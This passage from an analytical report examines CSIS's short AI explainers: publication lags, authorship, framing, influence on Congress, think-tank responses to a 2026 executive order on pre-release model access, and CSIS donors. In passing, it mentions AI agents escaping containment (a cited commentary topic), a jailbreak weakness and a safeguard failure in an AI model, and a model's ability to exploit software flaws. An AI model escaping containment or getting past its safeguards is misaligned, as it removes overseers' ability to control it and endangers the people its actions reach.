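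The column's ending is weaker. Reinsch compares technological competition to a marathon, in which a runner can trip a rival or run faster, and he prefers running faster. That is a sensible answer to foreign substitutes, but it does nothing about a jailbreak, since a more capable American model with the same weakness would be more dangerous. The essay form does let him admit that there may be no right answer, which is harder to do under a heading that asks what comes next.

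### Authors and delays

CSIS has published other Critical Questions pieces on AI. It lists one from December 2025 on a proposal before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission about very large electricity users, including data centres. CSIS scholars wrote another in January 2026 on AI and early warning of food crises. Emily Harding's piece from March, which CSIS also files under AI, is about the new US cyber strategy.

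The table covers Critical Questions pieces that CSIS has published since 2024 and that are about AI or appear in its AI listings. The lag is the time from the event, or from the last day of a summit, to publication. A dash means the CSIS listing does not give the information.

| Subject | Event | Published | Lag | Authors | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit | May 21–22, 2024 | May 23, 2024 | 1 day | Allen, Adamson | Wadhwani AI Center |
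| Paris summit | February 10–11, 2025 | February 2025 | 17 days at most | Caroli | Wadhwani AI Center |
| UN dialogue | September 25, 2025 | October 7, 2025 | 12 days | Caroli, Mande | Wadhwani AI Center |
| Genesis Mission | November 24, 2025 | December 4, 2025 | 10 days | Girishankar, Borges | Economic Security and Technology Department |
| FERC proposal | — | December 9, 2025 | — | Yang, Cai, Majkut, Zacarias | — |
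| Food security | — | January 20, 2026 | — | Curtis, Swanson, Welsh | — |
| Cyber strategy | — | March 9, 2026 | — | Harding | — |
| Anthropic's models | June 12, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | 4 days | Koren, Kurland, Mehta | Economics Program and Scholl Chair; Wadhwani AI Center |

The list is probably incomplete. In late June 2026, CSIS's AI page listed work from June 10 to June 26 but not the Anthropic piece, so a count based on topic pages will miss some publications.

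A one-day lag is easier for a summit, since the authors know the date in advance and can write the background answers early. The four-day lag for the Anthropic piece is more impressive, because Lutnick's letter came without public warning.

Where CSIS gives the authors' positions, a programme head or senior fellow usually wrote the piece, often with a more junior colleague. Girishankar is president of a department, Borges is a senior programme manager and Mande is a research assistant. The Anthropic piece, by contrast, has three authors, all senior.

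Their experience creates possible conflicts of interest, though it doesn't show that the analysis was biased. Kurland also advises at Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy. Aalok Mehta, the third author, led US policy at OpenAI and later worked on AI policy at Google, according to CSIS's *Aalok Mehta* page. Both companies compete with Anthropic.

### How the pieces frame AI

The Seoul, UN and Genesis pieces all open with a question about background, such as what happened before or what the new initiative is. The authors' opinions come later, so a reader who stops after the first answer will have a fair summary of the event but little idea of what they think of it.

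The two pieces from 2025 focus much more on competition between states than the one on Seoul does. The UN piece has "Global Power Shifts" in its title and devotes two of its six questions to American and Chinese motives. The Genesis piece gives China as the first reason for acting now and returns to "strategic competition" in its last sentence. This partly reflects the events, since the administration presented Genesis as a contest with China. Two other titles frame AI differently, the one on food security as a tool for humanitarian work and the one on electricity as a heavy user of power.

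Law gets little space in either piece. Caroli and Mande don't say whether anything agreed in the dialogue would bind a government. Girishankar and Borges note that an executive order can't create the trust and legal agreements needed for data sharing, but they don't discuss the limits of the president's authority.

AI safety was the main subject at Seoul. In the UN piece, it is one item on the dialogue's agenda, and A4 quotes Kratsios calling existential risk an "ideological fixation" without assessing whether he was right. The Genesis piece describes AI systems that would run research with considerable autonomy, but none of its questions covers how scientists would catch the systems' errors. Its closest point is a warning that models trained on sensitive federal data could leak information with military uses. The Anthropic dispute then centered on a failure of safeguards, but the government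 handled it as a matter of national security and trade law.

### The move to other labels

CSIS now publishes much of its quick work on AI under labels other than Critical Questions. It covered the AI Action Plan of July 2025 in an Experts React, *Unpacking the Trump Administration’s Plan to Win the AI Race* (2025). A group of specialists was a reasonable choice because the plan had more than 100 recommendations and the accompanying orders covered infrastructure, technology exports and alleged ideological bias in models.

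Mehta has mostly written Commentaries. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order to curb state AI laws, and CSIS published Mehta's essay opposing it the next day, as quickly as it had published the Seoul piece. His essay with Williams on the order of June 2, 2026 came out three days after the order, based on the date in CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*.

Mehta has also addressed AI safety more directly in Commentaries than most of the Critical Questions do. On August 24, 2026, he wrote about what the government should do when AI agents escape containment. On September 17, he asked whether the industry's growing support for "Pacing the Frontier", a call to slow automated AI development, would "actually change anything". CSIS also published a collection of takeaways from the Trump–Xi summit that month as a Commentary, although summits had been a typical subject of Critical Questions.

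At the end of October 2026, none of the ten latest items on the Wadhwani AI Center's page was a Critical Questions. Six were podcast episodes, two were Commentaries and two were events. The ten latest items in CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* listing from April didn't include one either. Ten items cover only about five weeks, and a weekly podcast takes up many of them, so these snapshots can't show that the Center has given up the format. CSIS as a whole still publishes them, and its *Economics Program and Scholl Chair in International Business* page lists one on new Canadian tariffs, dated July 21, 2026.

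Staff changes may explain part of the shift. CSIS (2025) announced Mehta as the Center's director on November 4, 2025, four weeks after the UN piece. Gregory Allen, the founding director, announced his departure in April 2026 in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* and handed the podcast to Mehta. Allen now runs his own firm, Decision Tree Research, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*. CSIS lists Caroli as a former senior fellow, so the Center has lost the people who led the writing of its Seoul, Paris and UN pieces. But Allen was already using podcasts for fast reactions in January 2025, so the shift began before Mehta arrived.

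## What influence in Washington can be shown

CSIS scholars testify to Congress, brief officials and host senators, but none of that shows the effect of a short question-and-answer piece. "Influence" can mean that people in government read a piece or cite it, that its authors have access to officials, or that an official decides something differently because of it. One of these often happens without the others. A congressional aide may read every piece without citing any, and a committee may invite an expert and then ignore the advice.

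Figures on who opened a piece, or a survey of congressional staff, would show whether it was read. Footnotes, hearing transcripts and news articles would show whether it was cited, while invitations and meeting records would show access. It is hardest to prove that a piece changed a decision. That would take drafts from before and after it appeared, or an official's account of the change, plus some reason to think nobody else had given the same advice. Clark and Roodman (2013), in a paper for the Center for Global Development, call think tank influence inherently difficult to measure and see limitations in every method researchers have tried.

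CSIS uses an easier standard for impact. Its profile on the donation site Benevity, *Center for Strategic and International Studies Inc*, says it has impact when its research "helps to inform the decisionmaking of key policymakers". A briefing could meet that standard even if the official then did what they had already planned.

Political scientists have tried to distinguish whether Congress hears think tanks from whether it acts on what they say. *Getting the message across* (Lerner 2018) used records of floor speeches and committee testimony to compare think tanks by ideology. Members of Congress cited the more extreme ones more often in speeches but called the more moderate ones more often to testify. If that pattern holds, a bipartisan institution like CSIS should have more success being called to testify than being cited in floor speeches. Lerner's earlier dissertation, *Using Ideas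 As My Maps* (2017), used software to look for passages of hearing testimony that reappeared in bills, including the Dodd-Frank financial reform. Reused wording is some evidence that Congress listened to a witness.

Looking for wording shared with government documents would be a poor way to show the influence of Critical Questions. The pieces come out after a rule or an order and paraphrase it, so most of the shared wording would have come from the government.

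Timing can also be misleading evidence of influence. The AI Diffusion Framework tried to close the cloud computing gap that Reinsch, Schleich and Denamiel had pointed out in 2023, but BIS had already used the rule they were explaining to ask for comments on that gap.

### Citations

The Congressional Research Service does research for members of Congress and their staff. Its 2025 report on advanced chips, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, has 65 notes. Four of them cite CSIS, referring to three works: an article by Allen and Benson on the chip equipment deal with Japan and the Netherlands, Allen's long report of December 2024, and a 2020 brief by Scott Livingston on the Chinese company Huawei. The notes don't identify any of these as a Critical Questions piece.

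On the October 2023 chip rules, CRS cites an explainer from a CSIS competitor, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise published it on December 4, 2023, about six weeks after the CSIS question-and-answer piece. CRS updated its report nearly two years later, when early publication was no longer an advantage. Three of the report's notes cite SemiAnalysis, a chip industry blog, so CRS does not avoid informal sources.

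This is only one CRS report, and there was little reason to cite any known Critical Questions in it other than those by Reynolds and by Reinsch and colleagues. No other CRS report is known to cite a Critical Questions piece on AI. There may be citations in hearing records, agency documents and major news outlets, since nobody seems to have counted them systematically. The latest AI piece in CSIS's listing, on federal AI spending, is dated September 22, 2026, so a lack of citations to it would not mean much yet.

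Explainers from other institutions do get press attention. CSET's *export controls* page lists its press mentions, including a Bloomberg article about a bill on AI chip exports to China that highlighted a CSET explainer. But even a long list of mentions would be weak evidence of influence on decisions. According to Transparify's *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, think tanks track their citations and downloads closely because they want donors to equate visibility with influence. Western News reports that Donald Abelson, who wrote *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, concluded that think tanks have less influence than their media profile suggests.

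Andrew Rich's book on American think tanks, as summarized by the political scientist R. Kent Weaver, found that efforts to make ideas more timely and visible often reduced credibility. The errors in the 2023 chip piece could lead a careful CRS analyst to prefer a later source, though there's no sign that anyone at CRS noticed them.

On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) argues that think tanks are less influential than they claim, and questions whether influence is the right measure. Usefulness is probably a fairer test of Critical Questions, which is meant to explain events. Readership figures would help show whether the AI pieces are useful, but none have been found.

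### Access to officials

The evidence of access is much better. CSIS says the Wadhwani AI Center's staff frequently advise officials of both parties through testimony, private briefings and published reports. Outsiders can't check the briefings, but testimony is public. Gregory Allen, by then a senior adviser at the Center, testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on December 2, 2025. He told the senators that he had previously worked at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center for three years (Allen, 2025).

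Invitations to testify before Congress are valuable but fairly common for think tanks. According to the Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Foreign influence?*, people from think tanks made up about 6 percent of House committee witnesses from 2011 to 2018, and nearly a quarter of those before the Foreign Affairs Committee.

The most prominent example of access is from June 21, 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched his SAFE Innovation framework for AI at CSIS. The framework put innovation first and included security, accountability, protection of democratic foundations, and explainability, meaning that users should be able to learn why a system gave a particular answer. Schumer also announced a series of "AI insight forums" where experts would advise Congress.

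Thomas Pritzker, chair of the host, CSIS, told the audience that Schumer chose CSIS because it was a bipartisan national security think tank, according to the transcript (CSIS, 2023). Schumer said the framework came from months of talks with more than a hundred developers, executives, scientists and others, so CSIS can take credit only for providing the venue, not for the framework's ideas.

Pritzker also described a private dinner at CSIS before the pandemic, where Schumer heard researchers from the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory discuss their work on quantum computing. Their team later became one of five federal centres. "Senator, that seed has grown," Pritzker said. The story shows that CSIS can bring a senator and scientists together, but not that the team would not have been chosen without the dinner.

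In late 2023 The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, called Allen "one of the most influential analysts in Washington" on chip export controls. It mentioned two new reports, on Huawei's latest phone and on allied views of the controls. The interviewer, Eliot Chen, had once been a researcher at CSIS, which makes the description less independent but is no reason to dismiss it.

This standing doesn't guarantee results. Allen told the magazine that few Republican leaders wanted looser technology controls on China. He also criticised policies that alarmed Beijing but still let it buy much of what it needed. In August 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of two AI chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

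All of this evidence concerns the institution, its people and its long reports. Schumer needed a venue, the Senate committee wanted a witness with experience in government, and The Wire China was interested in Allen's research. All three events could have happened the same way if CSIS had never published a Critical Questions on AI.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Washington readers also have plenty of alternatives to Critical Questions. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse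 for finding and fixing software flaws.

The order was largely a response to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit such flaws had worried officials since April. Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft with a 90-day window on May 21, but postponed the signing after advisers and technology executives objected.

The legal site Lawfare published Pompilio's summary, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), at 12:48 p.m. on the day of the signing. Longer responses followed within a week. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, collected ten signed reactions from deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published the views of two of its fellows, Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced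 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reprints the whole order with comments from five researchers between the clauses. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, offers three takeaways in *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026).

CSIS responded with the essay by Mehta and Williams, who put their conclusion, that accelerationists still rule, in the title. The essay has no numbered questions, and CSIS calls it "a new Commentary" on the essay's audio page.

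| Response | Date | Form | Main judgment | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues (Atlantic Council) | By June 3 | Ten short signed reactions | Divided, from "a landmark shift" to "modest by design" | Comparison with China; backlog at the existing vulnerability database |
| CNAS | June 3 | Comments on the full text | A voluntary scheme can work, but perhaps not for long | Models that companies use only internally escape review |
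| CSIS | June 5 | Commentary | Little appetite to regulate and little change in practice | Politics inside the administration; public opinion |
| German Marshall Fund | June 8 | Three takeaways | "Small but meaningful shift" | Staff numbers at the agencies involved |
| Ferren and Nguyen (CFR) | Undated | Two signed essays | Ferren: an "important first step" | Why fixing flaws is harder than finding them; how to define a covered model |

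Mehta and Williams point out that most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, so the order mainly extends existing practice to more agencies. They also describe the order as evidence of how much influence technology executives have over the White House.

CNAS is more useful for understanding what the order says. James Sanders notes there that the order covers only models a company plans to release, which could encourage companies to keep more models in-house. The German Marshall Fund's figures help show whether the government can do the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had fallen from 3,400 staff to 2,200, and CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees.

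The full text also shows errors in some of the commentary. The introductions to the Atlantic Council and CNAS pages say the 30 days come before a model's public release. In the order, they come before its release to trusted partners, which may be months earlier. CSIS and CFR get this right. In the Atlantic Council collection, Matt Petit says the order prohibits agencies from "mandating pre-release code-audits, licensing, or permitting regimes". He puts those words in quotation marks, but they aren't in the order. The relevant clause says only that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

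The difference soon mattered, because only a week after Mehta and Williams declared the accelerationists in charge, the Commerce Department used separate export control powers to impose its licence requirement on Anthropic's models. The department soon backed down, so this didn't prove them wrong, but their title was too confident for such a volatile administration. Caleb Withers of CNAS made a comment that holds up better, writing that developers would remain mindful of the government's "carrots and sticks" even under a voluntary framework.

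The responses also overlap, which makes influence even harder to trace. Mehta and Williams, Ferren, and the Atlantic Council's Sara Ann Brackett all question or remark on the Treasury's leading role. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council and Daniel Remler of CNAS both raise concerns about moving work away from CAISI. If the administration later gave CAISI a larger role, several think tanks could claim credit, and only someone inside the government could say whether any of them had influenced the decision.

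### Funding and independence

Many companies with a stake in AI policy give money to CSIS. CSIS's *Corporations* page lists Amazon and Qualcomm in the top band, $250,000 and up. Google, Microsoft, Samsung and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, are in the $100,000 to $249,999 band. Nvidia, Meta and the Semiconductor Industry Association each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Anthropic and OpenAI are not listed. According to CSIS's *Our Donors* page, the lists cover gifts of at least $5,000 in the year to September 2025, but the *Corporations* page is undated and may cover a different year.

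The Wadhwani Foundation, which shares its name with the AI Center, is in the top band of CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* list. CSIS says this list shows donors "and their related programs", but it contains only names, so readers can't tell how much of the foundation's money goes to the Center. The list also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, which both support work on the risks of advanced AI. Governments of countries with large chip industries also give to CSIS. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in the top band of its *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* list, and the Netherlands is in the lowest.

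The lists don't show whether Nvidia or the Semiconductor Industry Association, which the 2023 chip piece quotes, gave money that year. There are simpler explanations than these gifts for the piece's industry-friendly choice of questions, such as the availability of company statements in the first week. CSIS scholars have also argued against the industry's interests. Allen told The Wire China that Chinese stockpiling had brought chip sales forward, which reduced the losses companies could fairly blame on the controls.

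Critics of think tank funding mainly worry that audiences don't know about it. The New York Times reported that members of Congress were often unaware of think tank witnesses' financial ties to industries. Senator Richard Blumenthal said such witnesses could make "a very deceptive and false claim to credibility". The examples in that passage involve people at Brookings and the Center for American Progress, not CSIS. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes numerous loopholes in a House rule requiring witnesses to disclose ties to foreign governments.

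CSIS responds by promising "full transparency" on its *Financial Information* page, with a donor list updated every year and a note of any specific project support on the publication itself. This is an improvement on about a decade ago, when *Heavy Hitters, Deep Pockets* quoted a call for CSIS to list its donors and their amounts comprehensively. CSIS still gives donation amounts in bands, not exact sums.

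But the promise about individual publications covers only support for a specific project. A company's general gift appears on the donor list, where a reader of a single article is unlikely to look. For example, Tech Policy Press traced the report that set off the dispute over Anthropic's models to a researcher at Amazon, which is in the top band of CSIS donors. Amazon's support doesn't show that it affected the Critical Questions on the dispute, but a reader would reasonably want to know about it, and CSIS's policy doesn't require the piece to mention it.
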